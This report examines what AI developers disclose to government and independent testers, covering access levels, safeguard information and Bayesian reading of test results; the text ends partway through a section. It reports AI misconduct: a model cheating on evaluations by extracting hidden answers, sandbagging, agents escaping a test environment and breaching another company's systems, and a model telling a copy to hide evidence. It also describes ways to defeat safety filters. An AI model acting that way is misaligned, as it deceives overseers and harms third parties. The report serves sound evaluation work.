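# Transparency in government testing agreements with AI companies: how much developers tell evaluators

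## Government testing agreements and the information that passes through them

A government testing agreement is a document, usually voluntary, that sets out how an AI developer and a public testing body will work together. The developer lets the body's staff run experiments on one of its models, often before public release, and the staff tell the developer what they found. In Britain the testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). In the United States it is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took a new name in autumn 2026. The developer holds most of the knowledge about a new model, so one criterion for judging a testing agreement is how much of that knowledge the developer shares with the testers.

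Testing bodies look mainly for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed as priorities misuse for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks, effects on people and society, the capacity to act with little human oversight, and the strength of safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit misuse). CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a narrower list of dangers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, along with assessments of foreign systems.

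Developers run tests of this kind themselves. One argument for having a government repeat them is that developers have an interest in the result, and another is that a state body can use secret information about who might attack and how. In 2024, AISI did not think the science was mature enough for a test to certify that a system is safe. It described an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

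### The testing bodies and their agreements

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) states that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute on testing since it began, and announced a further memorandum on joint research on 11 December 2025. The other dates come from the institute's own list of posts. AISI announced a partnership with its American counterpart in April 2024, described its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, and added a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026.

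The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 29 August 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "re-established" it, in NIST's phrase, as CAISI. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions that the parties had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships. By 12 October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Later that month, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the centre as "recently renamed".

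These arrangements are voluntary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. AISI therefore could not compel access in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The request covered models that the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). AISI regained access after 17 days.

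### One test, from first contact to release

AISI's 2024 account is detailed enough to follow a test from start to finish. Some specifics will have changed since, but the order of events is a useful guide to who tells whom what, and when.

AISI does much of its work before it gets access to a model. It designs and reviews its tests and drafts the results report with the findings left open. It calls this preregistration. The draft covers the background, the scoring, the form of the headline claims, and the rules for elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. AISI prepares this early because a release may be days or weeks away when testers first get access. From early on, each company and each exercise also has its own code name, and only staff on a named list can see the material.

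The developer then gives the testers access to the model. AISI asks for two versions, the one the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. AISI also wants to be able to switch the safeguards on and off, and to train the model further on AISI's own examples.

Information also passes from the developer to the evaluator. AISI wants regular technical discussions, before and during the test, with the people at the company who know the model best. It hopes to learn what the model can do, which elicitation techniques work on it, what safeguards the developer has built or plans to build for the released product, and what the developer's internal tests found. Testers can use those internal results to calibrate their own tests. If the developer's staff got a model to complete a hacking task and the government's staff could not, the government's set-up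 is probably at fault, and there may still be time to fix it.

The testing itself goes in tiers, at least in the ideal form that AISI described:

- Automated tests come first. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks once quality checks and reporting are included, and AISI puts low confidence in them as a measure of the most a model can do.
- If they suggest a relevant jump in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as tailoring prompts to the model and devising new attacks on its safeguards.
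- A large jump, or a worrying result at the second stage, leads to several weeks of probing by subject experts. This can include experiments that compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

In the second flow, testers tell the developer what they learned, ideally before release. They may report that a particular kind of attack defeats the filters, or that the model complies with plainly harmful requests in some area, so that the developer can fix the fault. NIST said in 2024 that the American institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British partner.

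Testers also withhold some information from developers. AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its prompts, and it prefers not to reveal its full method. A test loses its value once a model has learned the answers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the American centre, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely circulated tests and that governments therefore need their own. In 2024, AISI was also still working out how to disclose findings that involve national security to developers.

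The developer then decides whether to release the model. Nothing in AISI's account gives the testers a vote.

The third flow, to the public, is the thinnest and least regular. A developer may describe the outside tests in its system card, the document it publishes at release about a model's tests and safety. The testing body may also publish a report, as AISI and the US institute did after their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. Many tests leave little or no public trace. NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that remained unreleased. In August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried an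 Associated Press report from November. Outsiders have to use this third flow to work out how much a developer told the testers, because the first flow is private.

### Model access and model information

A developer can give an evaluator both model access and model information. Model access is what the evaluator can do with the model, such as send it prompts, read its answers and perhaps inspect its internal workings. Model information is what the developer tells the evaluator about the model, its training, its safeguards and the results of internal tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access, information and the time allowed for the work as separate aspects of an evaluation.

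Suppose a tester sends a model two hundred questions about growing a dangerous virus and gets refusals or vague replies to nearly all of them. She can ask whatever she likes and read every answer, but nobody has told her which version of the model she is using or what filters are in place.

A model that fails to answer an evaluator's dangerous questions may simply not know the subject. It may also know the subject well but never receive the questions, because a separate program filters them out. Or the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words, may tell it to decline. In the last two cases, the evaluator has measured the safeguards rather than the model's ability. If she reports low risk, her result is a false negative, because someone who got around the safeguards would have a capable assistant. Charnock and colleagues give this as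 a reason to show evaluators the system prompt, which helps them distinguish a lack of ability from an instruction to hold back.

Which version evaluators test matters because developers may keep changing a model during testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that the copy an evaluator receives can end up too different from the one the developer releases. The test results might then be correct for that copy but not apply to the released model. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models to gain time, but concedes that nobody has settled how similar a proxy must be. To judge the similarity in a given case, testers need to know what the developer changed between the two models, which they cannot learn by sending the proxy more prompts.

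The developer could answer both of her questions in a short email. More access would help with one of them, since a tester who can turn the filters off can measure the model without them, even if she never learns how they work. It would help much less with the other. Conversely, a reviewer with all of the developer's test reports and no way to run the model can find mistakes in the reasoning but cannot try any attacks.

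Public statements about testing agreements often concern access. NIST says that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", which is probably the most useful kind of access for measuring what a model can do. This statement leaves open whether the developers also shared their internal results or explained how the safeguards in the released product work. The same announcement says that the agreements "support information-sharing", without specifying which information.

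### The criterion

The criterion is whether the developer tells evaluators enough, early enough and in a form that can be checked, for their findings to deserve weight. An evaluator here is anyone outside the developer who tests or reviews the model, including private groups such as the non-profit METR as well as governments. "Weight" means how far the findings should change the mind of a reader, such as a minister or a business customer.

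An evaluator has enough information when it lets them rule out other explanations of a result. The tester with the virus questions needed two facts. Someone judging whether a model hides its abilities during tests would need much more, so the amount depends on the claim being tested.

The timing of a developer's disclosures matters because AISI has its methods written and approved before the model arrives, and its quickest round takes a week or two. If testers receive a description of the safeguards on the last day, they can change the wording of the report, but it is too late to change the tests. If they receive it a month earlier, they can use it to choose which attacks to prepare.

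The last part, checkable form, concerns whether the evaluator can check a statement or must take it on trust. Charnock and colleagues propose a scale for sharing internal test results that runs from attestations at the low end to complete reports and transcripts at the high end. An attestation is a formal statement that something is true, and it can be as short as a yes or a no. A developer that attests that its own results agree with the evaluator's has given some information, and has something to lose if the statement is false. But the attestation alone doesn't let the evaluator look for a badly designed test or a selective summary that would make it misleading, whereas transcripts do.

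Knowing how much developers tell evaluators leaves much about a testing agreement unsettled, including how competent the testers are. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access to imitate an attacker's tools. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI would have needed to make these changes to its own practice however much the developers had told it.

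The criterion also doesn't measure an evaluator's funding or independence. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Even if a developer shared everything with such a body, the body might lack the staff to read it or the freedom to report its findings.

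A developer that has been entirely open with the testers can still release a model despite their warning. NIST describes the product improvements that come out of its agreements as voluntary.

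## What a developer can share, and what each item tells an evaluator

Charnock and colleagues sort the non-public facts about a model into four types: its training data, its deployment configuration, the developer's internal evaluations, and its safeguards. For each type, they set out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure. They drew the items from published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on openly available models, and sorted them using earlier literature and discussions with experts.

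The levels mostly follow how sensitive the material is. In this scheme, a company shares the minimal items if it puts security ahead of accurate testing, and the comprehensive ones if it puts accuracy first or has found a safe way to share. A minimal item can therefore matter more to a tester than a comprehensive one. For example, the system prompt is a minimal item, but a tester without it may misread every refusal.

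### Training data

At the minimal level, the developer names the topics and websites it left out of the training data, the dual-use topics it left in (subjects such as virology, which have peaceful and harmful uses), and the subjects that its fine-tuning and safety training covered. A tester can use this information to form a rough idea of what the model might know. If the developer left out papers on making viruses more infectious but the model still answers questions about them, either some of that material got into the training data or the model can work out the answers from related material. The developer also shares the model specification, a document that describes how it wants the model to behave, which helps the tester tell a fault from intended behaviour.

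The substantial items are the proportion of the data that is dual-use, an estimate of how much of this material got past the filters, and a breakdown by language and medium, such as text or images. They help a tester decide what to focus on. If far more hazardous chemistry got past the filters in Russian than in English, she should write some of her questions in Russian.

Comprehensive disclosure covers what the whole dataset contains, including the split between real and synthetic material, and how the developer collected, filtered and generated it. It also includes a controlled way to search the data, so that testers can check whether their test questions are in it and have therefore lost their value.

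Information about training data is most useful for choosing tests and explaining odd results. It doesn't show for certain what a model can do, because models can fail to learn things that were in their data and can combine harmless facts in harmful ways.

### Deployment configuration

RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes an AI model, the trained network itself, from an AI system, something larger built around the model. Configuration information describes the system. The minimal items are the system prompt and the model's "affordances", which are its permissions, its tools and its scaffold (the software around a model that lets it work through a task in many steps). The system prompt helps an evaluator tell whether a model is unable to answer or has been instructed to refuse, as in the earlier case of the virus questions. The affordances show which harms the model could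 cause. For example, a model that can only write text can describe a cyberattack, but it might carry one out if given a command line and an internet connection.

At the substantial level, the developer adds how the model connects to tools and data, and the settings it uses when the model runs. Some of these settings control how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and another controls how long the model reasons before it answers. More reasoning generally improves performance, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public testing bodies that includes the British and American ones. A tester who unknowingly runs a model at medium reasoning effort will therefore underestimate the performance of a product that the developer sells at maximum effort.

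The comprehensive item is the scaffold's architecture, meaning how it builds prompts, manages the loop of actions and results, and filters material from outside sources. Charnock and colleagues note that a different scaffold can change performance significantly with the same model. A tester who knows the design can rebuild the scaffold, or at least judge whether her own is weaker. She can also try to get a malicious web page past the filter.

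### Internal evaluations

At a minimum, a developer can state whether its test runs conflicted with one another, whether the model showed dangerous tendencies, and which elicitation techniques it used. OpenAI once gave METR such an attestation, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. METR could infer from this only that OpenAI knew of no contrary result.

Substantial disclosure adds a description of the methods, how often the developer ran the tests, the sample sizes, the confidence intervals, and how much of the range of possible cases the tests covered. Sample size alone can change the meaning of a result. If a model failed all of 20 hacking tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would have about a one in twenty chance of failing all 20 (0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.05). If it failed all of 300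 tasks, the same reasoning would rule out a success rate much above 1%. An evaluator told only that the model failed the hacking tests couldn't distinguish between these two results.

At the comprehensive level, evaluators get full reports, transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave, analyses of how well the safeguards worked, and acceptable-use policies. Full reports and transcripts can reveal that a test was badly designed or that a developer gave results only with the safeguards switched on. They also help evaluators judge whether good behaviour is genuine or whether the model recognised the test. Charnock and colleagues mention that the evaluator Apollo Research worried that such recognition might explain the low rates of deception it saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

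In June 2026, OpenAI's internal scores made a practical difference to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR was testing the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if it excluded those attempts. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion is reasonable,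 but it depends on OpenAI's numbers more than a reader would expect of an outside evaluation.

An evaluator with the full report can also dispute the developer's reasoning. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was more favourable about another Anthropic document, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. After reading the unredacted text, METR (2026) thought that the document generally presented its evidence clearly.

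### Safeguards

At a minimum, a developer can share a list of its safeguards, the types of incident it tracks, and the known vulnerabilities. The list of safeguards shows testers what they have to get past. If testers know the vulnerabilities, they don't spend days rediscovering weaknesses that the developer has already found.

Substantial disclosure describes how the filters, monitors and refusal logic fit together, how well the classifiers that flag dangerous inputs and outputs perform, and the thresholds at which they act. A tester can use the design to look for gaps. If a filter reads each message separately, she might split a forbidden request across several messages. She can use the performance figures to judge roughly how much effort to put in. If a filter caught 95% of dangerous requests and each attempt were independent, a tester who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding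 at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be well above or below this, but a tester who knows the catch rate can see that three blocked attempts are only weak evidence that the filter is secure.

Another substantial item is what the developer does to keep the model's chain of thought faithful, meaning an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. This affects how far an evaluator can rely on the reasoning she reads. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had not trained against the chain of thought, since such training pressures a model to conceal its intentions. METR could not have learned how OpenAI trained the model from the chain of thought itself.

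The comprehensive items are direct access to the classifiers, the datasets used to train the model to refuse (including attack prompts), and details of internal protections such as employee access rules. With the attack prompts, an evaluator can check whether her own attacks differ from those used in training. This matters because a model may refuse every attack it was trained on but still comply with a new one.

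### Versions and internals of the model

Charnock and colleagues list model access separately, using three grades from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access lets the evaluator see and change all of them. Charnock and colleagues count several special versions of a model as black-box access because an evaluator still only queries them.

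A tester can measure what the safeguards contribute by running the same questions on a helpful-only model and on the version with every safeguard in place, then comparing the scores. If she can also switch the filters on and off, she can tell how much of the difference comes from the filters and how much from the refusal training.

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved at various points in training, help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. If an earlier checkpoint beats the finished model at virology, later training may have taught the model to hold back. An evaluator who receives only the final model cannot make that comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of sampling 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained snapshots. Anthropic then had another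 Claude model grade each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness.

The raw chain of thought can show whether a model that gave a wrong answer tried to get it right or chose not to. It can also show that the model noticed the test, as when METR found GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. If the chain of thought contains no such reasoning, that is weaker evidence that the model didn't notice, since a model may notice a test without writing about it.

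Log-probabilities, a form of grey-box access, show how likely the model was to produce each word, including words it did not output. Suppose a model gives a correct and dangerous answer 1% of the time. A tester who samples 100 answers has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of never seeing it. If the answer is short and she knows what it is, she can calculate its probability from the log-probabilities even if it never appears in her samples. This helps much less with a long hacking task, which a model could complete in many ways.

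Fine-tuning, also in the grey-box group, lets the tester train the model further on her own examples. It gives a more reliable upper estimate of the model's ability, because a few hundred examples of a task can bring out skills that prompting misses. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for models that customers can also fine-tune. The grey-box group also includes the safety classifiers' responses, which show what stopped a given request, and some of the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

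White-box access lets an evaluator change the model's activations, work with gradients (which show how a small change to the internals would shift an output), and fine-tune the model towards any goal she can write as a formula. In principle, this exposes behaviour that never appears in ordinary answers, but the evidence comes from openly available models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

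### Why access and information cannot fully replace each other

A developer worried about revealing its methods might offer deeper access instead of documents, and Charnock and colleagues accept that this can partly work. They also suggest that richer information can partly make up for a short test by helping evaluators interpret their results faster. But they conclude that access, information and time do not appear to be substitutes for one another. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the input that makes a model behave differently. An evaluator who can only query the model will find a backdoor very hard to detect, even with the whole training dataset and the model specification.

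Documents also describe what a developer believes about its model, and the developer may be wrong. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for a similar reason, which is that it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The paper's further claim that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice is too strong. This holds only if the evaluator is querying the system that people will use, with the same settings, and she needs information from the developer to know that.

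In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far an auditor can substitute one resource for another. They varied how deep into a model the auditor could see, the number of queries allowed, and the size of the "probe", a small neural network that did the auditing. They scored two of the three tasks by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

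In one task, a dishonest developer reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditors who saw only the model's final yes/no prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of how many queries they made or how large their probe was. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05. In a different task, auditors had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries helped a lot there, but deeper access hardly helped, as expected, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

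Their third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. However, when the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access. In that case, an auditor would have gained more from knowing what kind of lie to look for.

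The value of deeper access therefore depends heavily on the question an evaluator is asking. Goyal and colleagues used small purpose-built classifiers in two of their three tasks and did not vary documentation or logs, so their study doesn't show how far information can substitute for access. They cite an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered it, while a team with only an API (a remote interface for sending queries) did not. The successful team had both more access and more information, so the exercise can't show which made the difference.

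In summer 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an incident in which the company's internal agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers could not query the model involved. They could study what the agents had done, but they could not rerun the situation to see whether the model would do it again.

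### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine their lists into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level before it. They assume at least 20 business days of testing at every level.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Black-box access, minimal information | Grey-box access, substantial information | White-box access, comprehensive information |
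| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning to a custom goal; direct use of classifiers |
| Training data | Excluded and dual-use topics, model specification, fine-tuning subjects | Nothing | Detailed contents, curation methods, safety protections |
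| Deployment configuration | System prompt, affordances | Tool and data connections, run-time settings | Scaffold architecture |
| Internal evaluations | Assertions about test runs | Detailed methods alongside results | Full reports and transcripts, safeguard analyses |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards, filter design and refusal logic, performance figures | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety datasets, internal access rules |
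| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The labels only loosely match the contents. AL1 is labelled "minimal information", but its safeguards row includes the design of the filters, the refusal logic and the performance figures, which the paper elsewhere classes as substantial. The paper includes them because the European Union's code of practice requires outside evaluators to assess how well safeguards work, and evaluators can't do that from a bare list. The row also omits the list of incident types and known vulnerabilities, which the paper classes as minimal.

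AL2 has the reverse problem. Despite the label "substantial information", a developer that moves up from AL1 to AL2 tells evaluators nothing more about its training data or safeguards. For training data, this is because AL2 describes the state of the art, and no company could be found that had gone further. AL2 mainly adds model access. A developer could truthfully announce AL2 testing even if the testers had no idea how much hazardous material had got past its data filters.

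One of the paper's tables classes filter thresholds as substantial information, while another lists them only at AL3. The scheme can still be useful, and the paper says it will probably be revised. The levels are based on what companies had publicly reported sharing, which may differ from what they actually shared and from what evaluators need. A testing agreement would do better to name the items to be shared, because a promise of "AL1" or "substantial information" would leave room for argument.

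### Versions, later changes, incidents and internal use

None of the four types of information covers the identity of the model under test. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change before release, but they present this as a drawback of long tests and don't include it in any of their lists. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) includes version and configuration records among the things an evaluator needs from a developer.

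Such records matter because the model behind an interface can change without notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers have swapped in weaker or compressed models when their servers were overloaded, and have updated models mid-evaluation in ways that invalidated earlier results. The International Network recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the settings and whether safeguards were on. It also suggests checking for a degraded copy by doing a small trial run and comparing the results with the developer's reported scores. This takes little effort, but it only works if the developer has shared its scores and the conditions under which it got them. SecureBio says in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* that it asks for snapshots as close as possible to the deployed configuration, as well as versions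 without safety filters or safety training, and then discloses which ones it received.

Even if the tested system is an exact match on the day of the test, it may not stay one. The developer can add a tool, relax a filter or route some users' questions to a different model without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and argue that audit findings should come with stated assumptions and expire when those no longer hold. To apply this rule, the evaluator has to hear about changes after her test has ended. With a list of what changed between the test and the release, she could work out which findings still apply and which tests to repeat.

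Charnock and colleagues give incidents slightly more attention, but cover only a list of the types that a developer tracks. Accounts of the incidents themselves are much more informative. During the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI told METR about cases from its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR concluded that the model had some plainly undesirable tendencies. The reports also reassured METR somewhat, because they showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour and that the company would disclose it. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection. METR could not have drawn these conclusions about the monitoring from a few days of outside testing.

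The largest omission is how the company uses the model internally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues observe that most outside evaluations have tested a model through an API, and so give limited scrutiny to the risks that arise when developers use the model for their own research and code. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public facts about how they used and monitored AI internally. This information let METR assess whether AI agents at these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. An evaluator can learn about means, and something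 about motive, by experimenting on a model. But opportunity depends on what the agents are permitted to do and how they are monitored, which an evaluator has to learn from the company.

### The access table in "Frontier AI Auditing"

Brundage and colleagues published their own table of access types in the same month as Charnock and colleagues, and it fills many of these gaps. It lists the history of a model's checkpoints and related versions, system logs, monitoring dashboards, and records of how the company used its computing power. Its governance items include internal incident reports, the messages in which staff escalated a problem, board minutes, and interviews with employees. It also lists user complaints and public documents.

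Brundage and colleagues' table is wider than Charnock and colleagues' lists because it is meant to help auditors judge a whole company, while the lists are meant to improve tests of dangerous capabilities. A tester who has three weeks to answer a virology question has little use for board minutes, but governance information can help her decide how far to trust the other material she receives. If she learns that the team that wrote a safety report also had to meet the launch date, she has a reason to ask for the transcripts behind the report. The table gives each item only a one-line description and does not grade items by depth or explain what a particular test needs, so Charnock and colleagues' lists are easier to turn into a request.

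The two papers also use the same words for different things. Charnock and colleagues class the raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models as black-box and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, but Brundage and colleagues class both as "outside-the-box", a category that also includes documents, source code and training data. Brundage and colleagues are also inconsistent in their own usage, since the lowest of their four assurance levels offers "black-box" access that includes the chain of thought. A reader who is told that a testing body had "grey-box access" therefore learns very little unless the items are listed.

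### What to ask for when time is short

The International Network calls it an open question which items evaluators with few resources should prioritise. The order below is a judgement and assumes a test of dangerous capabilities. The facts that could invalidate the most results if missing come first, with preference given to those a developer can supply quickly.

1. The exact version under test, and every known or planned difference from the version for release. All the other results depend on this, and it is quick to supply.
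2. The system prompt and the state of each filter, together with a helpful-only version. Without these, a tester risks the same false negative as in the virus example.
3. The tools, scaffold and reasoning effort of the released product. A test under weaker conditions will understate what users can do.
4. The developer's own scores on similar tests, with sample sizes and elicitation methods. They are the fastest check on the tester's own set-up.
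5. Known vulnerabilities and recent incidents. These show where the model has already failed, which is a better starting point than a guess.
6. The design of the filters, if the test covers safeguards. If it covers only the model's underlying ability, this can wait.

Detailed training-data breakdowns and white-box access rank lower because they take time to use. Charnock and colleagues likewise say that extensive information loses value when evaluators have no time to read it. If the worry is that the model conceals its abilities, the raw chain of thought and the earlier checkpoints should move up to second place, because a model that sandbags could produce the same low scores even with every filter switched off.

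## How missing information changes what a test result means

Two testing bodies could each report that they found no sign of a dangerous capability in a new model. One report could still deserve far more weight than the other, because its test was more likely to detect the capability if the model had it. Developers hold much of the information that testers need to raise that likelihood, or even to estimate it.

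### One clean result

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, quantifies this difference. The new odds that the belief is true are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

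The numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Her test wrongly flags 5% of the models that lack the capability (its false-alarm rate). The table shows the results of applying the test to 1,000 imaginary models, 200 of which have the capability.

| | Test detects the capability 40% of the time | Test detects it 90% of the time |
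|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 80 | 180 |
| Dangerous models missed | 120 | 20 |
| Safe models flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Safe models cleared | 760 | 760 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 120 of 880, or 13.6% | 20 of 780, or 2.6% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 80 of 120, or 67% | 180 of 220, or 82% |

A negative result from the weaker test lowers the chance of danger from 20% to only about 13.6%, while the same result from the stronger test lowers it to about 2.6%. If the evaluator doesn't know which test she has and considers them equally likely, her estimate should be about 8.4%. If her test was the stronger one, not knowing this means she loses much of the reassurance the result could have given her.

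Missing information weakens alarming results less than reassuring ones. A flagged model is probably dangerous in both columns, and a tester who gets a dangerous answer can ask an expert whether it is correct. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) similarly argues that a harmful output testers can reproduce shows that the model can produce it, which no number of harmless outputs can disprove. A developer that tells evaluators little therefore mainly weakens the reassuring findings it would like to cite.

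### How the developer can raise the detection rate

Suppose the weaker test detects only 40% of dangerous models because safeguards hide the capability in half of them, and the tester's prompts and tools bring it out in only 80% of the rest. If the developer supplies a helpful-only version, which lacks those safeguards, detection rises to 80%, and a model that passes the test has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the developer also explains which elicitation methods worked in its own tests, and this raises detection to 90%, that chance falls to 2.6%.

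This calculation assumes that the helpful-only version is otherwise as capable as the original. It also assumes 90% detection, which may be more than real tests can achieve. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Charnock and colleagues claim only that helpful-only models give a better understanding of the potential upper bound on dangerous capabilities.

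The false-alarm rate also matters, and testers can easily overlook it when they are proud of an attack that nearly always works. Kaur compares two imaginary procedures that each draw harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models. One also draws it from 10% of safe models, so a failed attempt is 9 times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. The other draws it from 85% of safe models, so a failed attempt is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. An evaluator who knows only the 90% figure can't tell these procedures apart. The developer could help by reporting how often the same procedure succeeded against earlier models it had good reason to consider safe.

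Kaur also calculates how much weaker the evidence from a clean result becomes when the harm is rare. Suppose a model produces no harmful output on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of 520 prompts. That result favours a misbehaviour rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur gives the second figure as its inverse, a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which is close to no evidence.

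The benchmark is the same size in both cases, so an evaluator who hears only that a model "passed 520 safety prompts" doesn't know which case applies. She needs the scoring rule, because a stricter rule counts more outputs as harmful and so makes harmful outputs less rare. Incident rates from the developer's own monitoring would also help her guess the order of magnitude of the harmful output rate. Kaur's formula treats the prompts as roughly independent, which overstates the evidence from most benchmarks because they often include many variants of one question.

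### Three passes out of how many?

A developer can also give a misleading picture using only true results. In another example with invented numbers, a dangerous model passes each safety test half the time and a safe model passes 95% of the time. The tests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the chance of another.

Suppose the developer and the evaluator agree on three tests in advance and the model passes all of them. A safe model would do this 86% of the time (0.95³) and a dangerous one 12.5% of the time, so the result favours "safe" by about 6.9 to 1. The chance that the model is dangerous falls from the earlier starting figure of 20% to about 3.5%.

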